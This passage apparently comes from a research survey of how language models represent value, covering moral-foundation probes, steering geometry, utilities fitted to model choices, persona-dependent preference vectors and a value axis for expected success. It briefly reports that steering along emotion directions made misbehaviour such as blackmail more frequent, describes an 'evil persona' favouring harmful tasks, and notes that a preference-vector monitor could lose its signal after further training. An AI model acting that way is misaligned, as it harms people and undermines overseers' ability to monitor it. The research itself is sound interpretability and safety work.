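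They also trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1 activations to sort sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. Its best accuracy was 65.6%, at layer 17. If the model represented only general goodness, the probe could tell virtue from vice but would have to guess which of the five foundations applied. With equally common classes, it would then be right at most 20% of the time.

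Yet even this result does not require a separate scale of good and bad for each foundation. Let t_f be a direction for the topic of foundation f, and g a single direction for goodness. The probe could score the classes as

virtue of f: (t_f + g)·h

vice of f: (t_f − g)·h

and pick the highest. It would be right whenever it identified the topic and the sign correctly. The sentences also contained keywords from moral dictionaries, such as "compassion", so the probe may have learned some of the vocabulary.

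The directions differed somewhat between English and Chinese. Probes for care scored about 28 percentage points higher when Hu and colleagues trained them on Chinese and tested them on English than the other way round. For sanctity virtues, training on English worked better, by about 30 points. The researchers suggest that the Chinese idea of benevolence covers more than the English idea of care. That may be right, but the English and Chinese sentences used keywords from different dictionaries, which could produce similar gaps.

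Reblitz-Richardson, whose probes contrast moral sentences with neutral ones, compared the directions for six moral foundations. At layer 7 of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the 15 pairwise cosines ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. The directions therefore overlap but are far from identical. Results were similar in a larger model and in one with a different architecture.

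How much the directions overlap depends on how one constructs them. At the first layer, the average cosine was 0.22 for trained probes but 0.41 for differences in means. Reblitz-Richardson also compared six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, with one shared set of neutral sentences, and got an average cosine of 0.53. With matched neutral sentences, the average was near zero. The shared set causes overlap because every direction is then the concept's average minus the same neutral average. Yu and colleagues subtract the same set of scenes to get all their main directions, so some of the overlap between those directions must come from this too.

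The choice of texts may matter even more. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the directions from 30 published scenes, five for each foundation, and compared them with the originals. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, whereas directions for different foundations within the original dataset averaged 0.41. Five scenes give a noisy direction, which lowers the cosines, but it is too early to call any of these vectors the model's direction for care.

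The two studies' results differ on some of the geometry. Loyalty and authority were the closest pair for Reblitz-Richardson as well, but their directions were about 71 degrees apart. Sanctity stood apart in most of the models of Yu and colleagues, but it grouped with care at 10 of 16 layers in Reblitz-Richardson's smaller study. These differences may come partly from how the studies measured closeness, because two directions can be far apart in angle and still give ordinary Reddit posts similar scores. Neither study recovered the theory's two groups. The smaller study's test could not have confirmed them anyway, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which made its lowest possible p-value 0.10.

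### A shared part and a specific part

The two positions are compatible if the earlier model of moral and self-interested value, with its shared valence component, holds for every kind of value. Each direction then consists of a shared part and a part of its own:

v_k = a_k g + u_k

Here g is a unit vector for general goodness, a_k measures how much of g direction k contains, and u_k is perpendicular to g. If each v_k has length 1 and the u_k are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between two directions i and j is a_i a_j. Every a_k would be close to 1 on the single-scale view and close to 0 on the view that the scales are wholly separate.

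Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is general goodness, the second is specific to fairness and the third is specific to loyalty. The directions are

v₁ = (0.707, 0.707, 0) for fairness

v₂ = (0.707, 0, 0.707) for loyalty

and their cosine is 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5. A text with an amount x₁ of fairness and x₂ of loyalty has the embedding x₁v₁ + x₂v₂. Its projection on v₁ is x₁ + 0.5x₂, so half of the loyalty leaks into the fairness score.

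A probe can avoid the leak by giving the first coordinate zero weight. The weights w₁ = (0, 1.414, 0) give w₁·v₁ = 1 and w₁·v₂ = 0, so they measure only fairness. Likewise, w₂ = (0, 0, 1.414) measures only loyalty.

| Text | Fairness, loyalty | Projections on v₁, v₂ | Probe scores | General goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I marked a stranger's exam fairly | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.71 |
| I split the prize evenly with my old teammate | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 1.41 |
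| I reported my best friend for cheating | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 | 0 |

Perpendicular probes can separate the two kinds of value perfectly, even though the directions of those values are only 60 degrees apart. This may partly explain why Reblitz-Richardson found a lower cosine between probes than between differences in means.

The example also shows why researchers can find one axis or several in the same model. Principal component analysis tends to find g because every kind of value contributes to it. For k unit vectors with an average cosine of c, and all pairs about equally close, the first component accounts for a share of roughly

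(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

of their total squared length. With six directions and a cosine of 0.26, the share is 38%, compared with 17% for perpendicular directions. Reblitz-Richardson confirms this formula on the real directions. A large first component is therefore another way of stating that the average cosine is positive, and not additional evidence for a common scale. Probes with suitable training texts can find the specific parts that remain.

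In the early training of the same small model, the part that the moral directions share seems to develop first. The average cosine between the directions was 0.06 before training and 0.34 after 5,000 steps. It then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, although probe accuracy hardly changed. The model may have first learned what moral texts have in common and later drawn finer distinctions among them. However, the shared part may still be emotional intensity rather than goodness.

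Subtracting two directions can show whether the specific parts do anything, because the shared part cancels if both contain the same amount of it:

v_i − v_j = (a_i − a_j)g + u_i − u_j

Yu and colleagues ran an experiment of this form, steering models along a direction from authority to care. They predicted that the models would put more weight on universalism and benevolence in Schwartz's questionnaire and less on tradition and conformity. The slopes had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 comparisons, which is some evidence that the specific parts affect behaviour. However, the comparisons overlap because some scores are averages of others. The same steering shifted self-described political views in the predicted direction in only 4 of 14 models.

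Adding directions has the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues designed a defence against harmful requests that uses a probe to detect each of five vices. When the probe's confidence exceeds a threshold, the defence adds the matching virtue direction in proportion to the excess. They report fewer successful attacks and fewer refusals of harmless requests. Suppose all five directions had cosines of 0.5 with one another, as in the example, and the defence added one unit of each. The shared parts would total 5 × 0.707 = 3.54 units along g. The specific parts are perpendicular to one another, so their combined length would be √5 × 0.707 = 1.58. A good result from such a mixture could therefore come mainly from general goodness. Comparing it with the result of adding a single virtue-minus-vice direction would show whether the separate foundations help.

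### Why steering spills over

A shared part also makes steering spill over from one kind of value to another. If a researcher adds α units of v̂_i to an activation, the new score along v̂_j is

(h + αv̂_i)·v̂_j = h·v̂_j + α cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is negative, the score falls.

This equation describes scores only at the layer where the researcher intervenes, and later layers could amplify or remove the side effect. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* tested the effect on a model's answers, using 28 directions in the input embeddings of Gemma 3 models, each built from ten pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel". The study moved a word's vector along one direction by 35% of the vector's length, restored the original length, and asked the model about the word on a different scale. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful"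 made the model more likely to associate it with "kind" than with "cruel".

These side effects on the answers were also proportional to the cosine, though the pattern was moderately weaker in Llama and Qwen models. If the cosines predict these effects, a developer can estimate before steering which other kinds of value will change, and by roughly how much. Many earlier researchers had treated such effects as random interference between features that share space.

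A developer can also try to prevent the spillover by steering along v̂_i − cos θ v̂_j. This leaves the score on v̂_j unchanged, but the effect is weaker, since each unit of α raises the score on v̂_i by only 1 − cos² θ, which is 0.75 when the cosine is 0.5. The effect may also be distorted. People who call something beautiful tend to call it kind as well, so beauty without kindness may not be what they mean by the word. The angle can also show how people associate two concepts. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which the angles between gender and intelligence directions in word vectors tracked long-term changes in how people connected the two.

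### Orthogonality depends on the inner product

All the cosines so far use the ordinary inner product. A model's behaviour doesn't determine this choice, at least at the last layer. There, the model scores each possible next token by the inner product of the activation h with an output vector y for that token. Suppose someone multiplied every activation by an invertible matrix A and every output vector by the transposed inverse of A. Then

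(A⁻ᵀy)·(Ah) = y·h

so the model would give exactly the same probabilities as before. But the angles between activations would generally change, and two perpendicular directions might no longer be perpendicular.

Park and colleagues proposed an alternative, the causal inner product, which aims to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. It uses the covariance matrix Σ of the model's output vectors:

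⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀΣ⁻¹y

This is the same as whitening the vectors, which means multiplying each one by Σ^(−1/2), and then taking the ordinary inner product. Whitening shrinks the coordinates that vary most, so that all of them have a variance of 1 and none are correlated.

The directions (1.73, 1) and (1.73, −1) have an ordinary cosine of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If the output vectors have a variance of 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the causal inner product of the two directions is 3/3 − 1/1 = 0, which makes them perpendicular. The first coordinate is the part they share, and whitening shrinks it because it varies more. Whitening is likely to shrink general goodness in the same way, since it is one of the main ways words differ.

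Whitening reduces side effects, but it also discards information that people use. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, the models' scores for 301 words correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7 on the 28 scales. Whitening the embeddings reduced the average correlation by about 20%. The causal inner product may therefore be better for steering one kind of value on its own, while the ordinary inner product is better for predicting how people will rate a word.

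The choice of inner product does not affect which kinds of value a linear probe can read, because changing the embedding h to Ah and the probe's weights w to A⁻ᵀw leaves every score the same. Fairness and loyalty in the example would stay separable whether the cosine between their directions was 0.5, zero or negative. Texts in which two kinds of value conflict are therefore a better test than angles.

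Reblitz-Richardson collected 300 dilemmas that set one moral foundation against another. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which is good as care but bad as obedience to authority. The probes only had to distinguish these dilemmas from neutral sentences. On average, about 12% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations, compared with 4% for foundations that were not involved. The model's activations reflect which concerns are in conflict, but the experiment did not test whether they represent the nurse's act as good in one respect and bad in the other.

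## Directions fitted to a model's own choices

Most of the directions described so far come from human labels or ratings, so even a perfect one shows only that a model represents what people call good, which may differ from what the model favours. To find out what the model favours, researchers give it many choices, convert the choices into numbers, and fit a direction to those numbers. Value still means the goodness of what a text describes, not the model's expected success, but it is now judged by the model's choices. Researchers in this area say a model "prefers" an option if it reliably chooses it.

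Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, call a representation evaluative if it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A model might represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. Descriptive directions can also predict choices well. If a model usually picks mathematics problems, a direction that represents whether a problem is mathematical will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore set three tests for an evaluative direction. It has to predict the model's choices across tasks and contexts. Its score for an option has to change when the model's preferences change, even if the option stays the same. Steering along it has to change what the model chooses.

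### From choices to utilities

The method for turning choices into numbers comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers gave each model each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and used the share of times it chose an outcome as the probability of that choice.

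Asking each question in both orders matters because models sometimes choose a letter regardless of the outcome it stands for. GPT-4o answered "A" when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and again when the options were swapped. In both orders, it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. GPT-4o therefore seems to answer "A" when the options are nearly tied, and averaging over the two orders correctly turns these answers into a probability of 50%.

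Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an option x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The option with the higher draw wins, so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It is 0.5 when z is 0 and 0.84 when z is 1.

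Suppose a model chooses writing a poem over formatting a spreadsheet in 16 of 20 trials, and solving an equation over writing a poem in 14 of 20. Let every variance be 0.5, so the denominator is 1. Since Φ(0.84) = 0.80 and Φ(0.52) = 0.70, the poem's utility is 0.84 above the spreadsheet's, and the equation's is 0.52 above the poem's. If we set the spreadsheet's utility to 0, the poem's is 0.84 and the equation's is 1.36. The predicted probability that the model chooses the equation over the spreadsheet is then Φ(1.36) = 0.91, or about 18 of 20 trials.

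This prediction could be wrong. If the model usually chose the spreadsheet over the equation, its preferences would form a cycle, and no three numbers could reproduce all its choices. The variances allow for options whose appeal varies. If the poem had a variance of 3.5, the denominator would be 2, and the same gap of 0.84 would give the poem only a 66% chance of being chosen over the spreadsheet.

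The formula closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model, and its zero point is just as arbitrary. But these pairs compare options as different as kayaks and asteroids, so the utilities put such options on one scale, unlike a reward model's scores.

Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predict the rest quite well. Mazeika and colleagues sampled 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible pairs, and tested the fitted utilities on others. The utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. More capable models were more consistent, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle.

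The researchers also checked whether the utilities behave like a value function in the reinforcement learning sense. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one, Bob works hard and has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If only the end states bring reward, a value function must satisfy

U(works hard) = 0.7 U(promoted) + 0.3 U(burns out)

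The utilities of more capable models came closer to satisfying such equations. The trend disappeared when the scenarios had unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This is moderate evidence that a state's utility reflects its likely outcomes, at least when the scenario is realistic.

When a model chooses between hypothetical options, nothing happens to it as a result, so its answers may not mean much. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and still found stable preferences. Many were shared between models, such as a preference for technical work over real estate work. But a preference found in one setting may not affect what a model does in another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices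 on average across seven models. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred the texts written for a high-utility outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. More evidence is therefore needed to show that a utility fitted to a model's choices is also a motive.

### Utility in the activations

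Mazeika and colleagues next looked for these utilities inside the models. They gave a model the text of one outcome at a time and trained linear probes on its activations to predict the outcome's mean utility and variance. In small models, the probes predicted the model's choices with near-chance accuracy. Accuracy rose with size from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B, where the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the utilities themselves did. In four Llama and Qwen models, the probes' error was also lower in deeper layers.

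These results show that a weighted sum of activations can predict a model's choices, and Mazeika and colleagues take them as direct evidence that large models represent utility. But part of the improvement with model size probably comes from the choices themselves. Small models choose less consistently, so even a perfect probe would predict their choices poorly. A probe could also predict choices without finding a representation of utility, because a mixture of descriptive directions, such as those for money, danger and tedious work, could rank many of the 500 outcomes in roughly the right order.

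### A preference vector

Gilg and colleagues went further by using tasks that a model can do. Their 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that put values in conflict. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B each saw two tasks at a time and chose which one to complete. The researchers then fitted utilities to these choices.

They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded the activation at the end of the user's message. They used ridge regression, which penalizes long weight vectors, to fit a linear probe to 4,000 of the tasks, and called the probe's weight vector the preference vector. Presenting each task separately avoids one problem with the Valence-Assent Axis, because the model is not about to answer "A" or "B" when the researchers record its activation.

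The probe's scores had high correlations with utilities from a separate round of choices between new tasks. For a harder test, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe to 13 and tested it on the one left out:

| Model | New tasks | New tasks on an unseen topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The small drop on unseen topics is good evidence that the probe does more than recognize topics, since knowing that the model likes mathematics helps little in ranking requests for fiction. The probe could still be relying on general properties of the request, such as being "clear" or "creative". To test this, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that turns text into vectors and never chooses a task. The probes on both language models beat this baseline, and the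 gap widened on unseen topics.

The comparison is useful, but the encoder's probe also learned from the model's utilities, so it may have picked up some evaluative information. The result also depends on the choice of encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, gives a correlation of 0.82 on unseen topics for Gemma and only 0.35 for a much smaller encoder. It also reports 0.63 for the version of Gemma without chat training. That version was never trained as an assistant that accepts some tasks and turns down others, so a good part of the signal may be descriptive information, or knowledge of what an assistant would choose.

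The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues fitted it only to tasks. On 500 true and 500 false statements that the models could reliably judge, the average scores of the two groups differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. This fits the overlap between goodness and assent that the Valence-Assent Axis showed in other models. It could also mean that a helpful assistant prefers saying true things.

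### When the preferences change

To test whether the score follows a change in preference, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and used prompts to change the model's persona. Chat models play a helpful assistant by default. One of the other personas was Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, supplied replies that complied with the requests, and scored the activation at the end of each reply.

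| Harmful score minus harmless score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma-3-27B | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the default persona, both methods scored harmless replies higher than harmful ones. Under the evil persona, the preference vector scored the harmful replies higher, while the encoder still scored them lower. A vector that measured only harmlessness would have scored the harmless replies higher under both personas. Not every added persona caused this reversal. Under Aura, a persona that claims to have subjective experience, the preference vector still scored harmful replies lower, but by a smaller margin.

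This is probably the best single piece of evidence that the vector is evaluative, but the sign changed only in Gemma and only at the end of the supplied reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the difference moved towards zero without crossing it. The encoder's difference also moved towards zero, from −3.23 to −1.01, so a reduction without a change of sign is much weaker evidence. A persona who always lies reversed the ranking of true and false statements in Gemma, but an instruction to lie also reversed the encoder's ranking.

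Smaller changes in preference gave more precise results. Adding "You adore cheese" to the prompt made Gemma and Qwen choose tasks about cheese more often, and raised the scores of those tasks. Across several subjects, with both liking and disliking prompts, the change in score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in behaviour. The correlation was 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese, and 0.88 when the prompt expressed a love of the subject and a dislike of the kind of task, or the reverse.

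In the subtlest version, the prompt was a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changed, for example from being fascinated by talks about AI to finding them painfully dull. The researchers compared the scores of 50 tasks under the two biographies. The task related to the changed sentence had the largest difference in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should not register such a small edit. That seems too strong, because a good text encoder could also represent that a request for such a talk suits a person who loves them. But the result does show that the score depends on how the task relates to the character, not just on the task.

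### One vector and several characters

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the preference vector fitted to Gemma's default assistant also works for six other personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker. If each persona had its own vector, the assistant's would either fail to predict the other personas' preferences or keep predicting the assistant's. For each persona, the researchers fitted new utilities to its choices and recorded new activations. Their baseline was the correlation between the persona's utilities and the assistant's, which is roughly how well a probe would do if it always predicted the assistant's preferences.

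The assistant's vector beat the baseline for all six other personas. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's utilities, but at +0.243 with the scores from the assistant's vector. A probe trained on any one of the seven personas also beat the baseline when tested on any other.

So the personas share some of their representation of preference, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Probes also stayed biased towards the persona they were trained on. Among the six personas other than the assistant, a probe's scores for a new persona had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities, but only 0.43 with the new persona's own. Training the probe on four personas instead of one, with 2,000 training tasks in total, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

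Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that the errors of all these probes lean towards one underlying set of preferences. One might expect such a lean if, as some people think, a language model is a single hidden agent that wears its personas as masks. The errors leaned towards the assistant's preferences no more strongly than towards those of several other personas, such as the mathematician.

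These results leave it unclear whether the model itself "favours" anything. A novelist can keep track of what a villain wants without wanting it. When Gemma plays Damien Kross, its activations might likewise represent what Kross would like. The three tests cannot distinguish this from an evaluation by the model itself, and the definition of an evaluative representation arguably does not require them to, because it refers to the current context. But a novelist also has their own preferences, which determine whether the book gets written. If a language model always acts through some persona, the persona's preferences may be the only ones that affect its choices. The preference vector would then measure what the current character favours, and a score read under one persona could be a poor guide to behaviour under another.

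### Steering the choice

The causal evidence in Gemma is strong. Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the activations over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other, scaling the vector to a fraction of the average activation length. As this fraction increased from −0.06 to +0.06 at layer 23, the probability of choosing the task that received the addition rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The researchers chose the largest strength after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory.

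The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Steering only one of the two tasks produced roughly half the change. When both tasks were harmless, steering one of them down worked much better than steering it up, perhaps because the model already rated most harmless tasks highly.

Steering also worked under the six other personas, moving the probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. The evil persona chose helpful tasks when the researchers steered towards them. This is evidence against the vector measuring only obedience to the persona prompt, since steering would then have pushed the evil persona towards harmful tasks. In open conversation, however, positive steering made the evil persona more evil, raising its rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant stayed at the bottom of the scale. The vector does not represent fixed content such as kindness or cruelty.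 It also affects how readily the model refuses harmful requests, so it may partly measure willingness to comply.

The researchers also gave Gemma the same pair of tasks in reverse order, copied the activation at the end of the user's message, and pasted it into the original run. This switched the model's choice in 57% of cases. Copying only one layer switched the choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34 and almost never after that. Steering the task text worked best earlier, at layers 17 to 26. A plausible explanation is that Gemma first evaluates the tasks, then stores its choice at the end of the message, where later layers read it.

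Steering had much less effect on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, the largest change in the probability of choosing a task was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. With much stronger steering, the largest change was still only between 0.05 and 0.17. Yet the Qwen probe was better at predicting utilities. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering may have been weaker because Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts. The Qwen vector has passed the test of prediction, has partly passed the test of changing preferences, and has so far failed the test of control.

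### Whether the direction is special

The preferences of personas created by training can be harder to predict with a probe than those of personas created by prompts. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to behave sadistically, and found that a probe could predict this version's utilities with a correlation of 0.71. But the default assistant's vector had a correlation of only −0.10 with the sadistic version's utilities, and the sadistic version's vector had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's utilities. In a smaller Llama model with eleven fine-tuned characters, the assistant's probe beat the baseline for every character, although the researchers chose the best layer for each one. The two experiments used different models and different training, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. A developer who monitors a model with a preference vector could still lose the signal after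 further training, when the model's preferences have changed the most.

The choice of tasks also affects the vector. When the researchers left out one of their five task sources and refitted everything, the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original.

Other directions besides the vector also predict choices. Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from Gemma's activations, fitted a second probe to what remained, and repeated the process, so that each new direction was orthogonal to the earlier ones. Predictions for new tasks on familiar topics hardly got worse, but predictions on unseen topics got much worse after the first removal. The later directions probably rely on facts about particular topics, such as which kinds of mathematics problem the model likes. But the second direction captured more than such facts, because it tracked preferences across personas almost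 as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

Removing the vector by directional ablation left Gemma's choice unchanged in 98–99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering worked best. Adding the vector is therefore enough to change a choice, but the model does not need the vector to make one. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many directions.

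Removing a random direction as a control changed more choices than removing the preference vector, with agreement between 75% and 96%. This is puzzling because Gemma's activations have 5,376 coordinates, so a random direction contains on average only 1/5,376 of an activation's squared length, and removing it should do very little. Until someone explains this result, it is safest to conclude only that the preference vector is dispensable. Removing a whole set of preference directions together would better test whether Gemma relies on them.

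### Emotion directions and preference

Researchers have also studied preference using directions for emotions, which they fit to texts rather than choices. In the best-known study, *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified 171 such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and made misbehaviour such as blackmail more frequent. The main axis of variation among the directions correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how positive each emotion is.

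Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the geometric part of the work in two small open models. They had the models write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions without naming the emotion, averaged the activations over each set of stories, and removed the main components of neutral stories. The first principal component of the resulting vectors correlated with human ratings at up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. However, the axis was not stable across layers. In Apertus it appeared only in the second half, and in Gemma it was strongest in the early layers and then faded. The researchers did not steer the models or measure their preferences, so the replication supports only the claim about geometry and does not test the one about choice.

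In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) directly tested whether a valence direction affects a model's choices. They built the direction from the difference in means between passages about good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread. A model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers ran the finished text through the model again, steering only during the visits to one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

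The text was the same in every steering condition, so only the stored activations could affect the choice. In five of seven open models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other one. The effect was not reliable in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma result is surprising because steering the same model with Gilg and colleagues' vector almost completely determined its choices. The two experiments steer at different points and offer different kinds of options, which may explain the discrepancy, but emotional valence and preference may also have different directions. Steering along both directions in the same experiment would help settle this.

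Berg and Kaiser also tested whose preference the steering changes. When they rewrote the text so that a person called Maya visited the zones, steering changed the model's own choice about as much as before. Steering also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own preference. The model apparently treats the zone as good or bad for anyone, which is closer to a belief about the zone than to a memory of how a visit felt.

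Their most informative result on the difference between knowing and favouring comes from the training of OLMo-2-32B. The valence direction was almost the same before and after the model was trained as an assistant, but steering with it hardly affected choices before that training. The effect appeared mainly during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In this model, then, a representation of good and bad existed before preference training connected it to choice.

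None of this shows that a model feels anything. Gilg and colleagues looked for evaluative representations partly because some philosophers hold that they are necessary for experiences that feel good or bad, but a model could have such representations without having the experiences. They state that their experiments do not test consciousness or welfare. They also suggest that if anything here has welfare, it is more likely to be a persona than the model, because having interests seems to require fairly consistent preferences. Berg and Kaiser argue that their results match several signs researchers use to recognize good and bad states in animals, but that probably no behavioural result could establish whether a model experiences such states.

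## Directions that track how well the model is doing

The preference vector scores a task before the model starts it. This section uses "value" in its second sense, the one from reinforcement learning, to mean the success expected from the current point in a task onward, given the model's current approach. Two research groups have found directions in language models that seem to track it. One group used transcripts of a guessing game, and the other trained models to find their way through a maze.

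### The hidden-criterion game

Jiang and colleagues wanted texts in which a model's prospects change at a known point, so they designed a game. A user supplies Wikipedia paragraphs one at a time, and a player rewrites each one to meet a secret criterion, such as containing a dash or naming a musical instrument. The criterion stays the same throughout the game. The user replies +1 if the new paragraph meets it and −1 if it doesn't, and the player has up to five attempts at each paragraph.

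Real games would have been messy, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 games in the style of Qwen3-8B, the model they were studying. In each game, the player guesses wrong until a randomly chosen paragraph, between the second and the sixth, where it finds the criterion. After that, it gets every paragraph right on the first attempt.

The researchers then ran the games through Qwen and recorded its activations on the first paragraph after the discovery. They split this paragraph at the token that met the criterion. If the criterion is a dash and the paragraph is "The museum opens at nine – the café opens earlier", the first five words come before the split and the last four come after it. For each game c, they subtracted the average activation before the split from the average after it, and then averaged over all N games:

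v = (1/N) Σ_c (h̄_after,c − h̄_before,c)

The value axis is the average of the differences across games. Averaging tends to cancel differences peculiar to one paragraph. For example, if one game gives a difference of (3, 1) and another gives (3, −1), the average is (3, 0).

Jiang and colleagues tested the axis on games with 25 new criteria. At layers 21 and 22, a random token after the split scored higher than a random token before it more than 95% of the time. They used layer 21 for most of their experiments.

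This accuracy is not very strong evidence that the axis represents value. The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position in the text would pass the same test. Expected success also hardly changes at the dash, because the player has already worked out the criterion and stated it in its reasoning. Suppose the player is 90% sure of its guess and carries out such plans 98% of the time. Its expected success is 0.88 before the dash and 0.90 after it. Whether the player has met the requirement yet changes much more, so the same contrast could produce a direction for "done".

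The words that the axis promotes don't clearly show whether it tracks how well the model is doing. Jiang and colleagues point to encouraging ones, such as the Chinese for "figure out a way" and "bonus points", but the top two mean "other problems" and "omission". The case for calling it a value axis therefore depends on how it behaves outside the game.

### Confidence, backtracking and code

The first tests outside the game used 455 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Qwen answered each question, and the researchers asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The score along the axis was higher on the word "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the score was higher on "no". This reversal rules out a direction that merely favours agreement. The study of the Valence-Assent Axis did not include such a reversed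 question.

The score also helped predict Qwen's confidence before Qwen replied. The researchers sampled the reply 100 times and counted Qwen as confident if it mostly said "yes". Averaged over the last ten tokens before the reply, the score was higher for a random confident case than for a random unconfident one more than 75% of the time.

The result was similar for backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Jiang and colleagues generated ten solutions to each question and searched them for phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on". About 35% of the 4,550 solutions contained at least one, and these solutions had lower scores on average than others of the same length. Harder questions probably cause more backtracking, which may explain part of the gap. But the score also dropped sharply just before the backtracking phrase, which question difficulty can't explain.

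The results for code are harder to interpret. The researchers compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with several damaged versions of each, and the correct version usually scored higher. Shuffling the lines produced the largest gap, 1.05 standard deviations, followed by replacing variable names with single letters, at 0.69. Real bugs and syntax errors produced smaller gaps. Renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, so an estimate of success should fall much further for a bug than for an unhelpful name, unless the model treats readability as part of the goal.

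The axis may partly track how predictable a text is to the model. Shuffled lines and single-letter names make code unusual, while a bug can be one wrong character in otherwise typical code. The AIME results also fit this explanation, because when a model represents its answer as correct, "yes" is also the more predictable reply. Comparing working code in a strange style with typical-looking code that fails could test this.

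### Steering the model's confidence

The steering results are harder to explain by predictability. Adding the value axis to Qwen's activations made the model predict more often that a half-finished AIME solution would be correct. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effect, and reversing the question reversed both effects. Adding the axis also reduced backtracking, while subtracting it increased backtracking.

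In programming tasks, positive steering led to shorter solutions with fewer comments and type hints (notes about what kind of data a variable holds). Negative steering led to longer solutions with rambling comments that explained the thought process. The value axes from several later layers had effects in the same directions.

Something along this direction therefore affects whether Qwen keeps or changes its approach. But these experiments measure confidence and style, and a confident model can be wrong. If the direction represents the model's own estimate of success, positive steering inflates that estimate, so the model should persist with bad solutions as well as good ones. Measuring how much accuracy falls under steering would show how useful the unaltered signal is.

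### Confidence or desirability

In the experiment with preferred words, such as "grapefruit", Jiang and colleagues trained the 50 copies of Qwen with direct preference optimization. After training, the models picked their preferred words 88% of the time, up from 27%. The share of trials in which the preferred word scored highest on the value axis rose much less, from 21% to 36.2%, although it rose in 44 of the 50 models. If the models simply picked the word with the highest value, the two measures should have been much closer.

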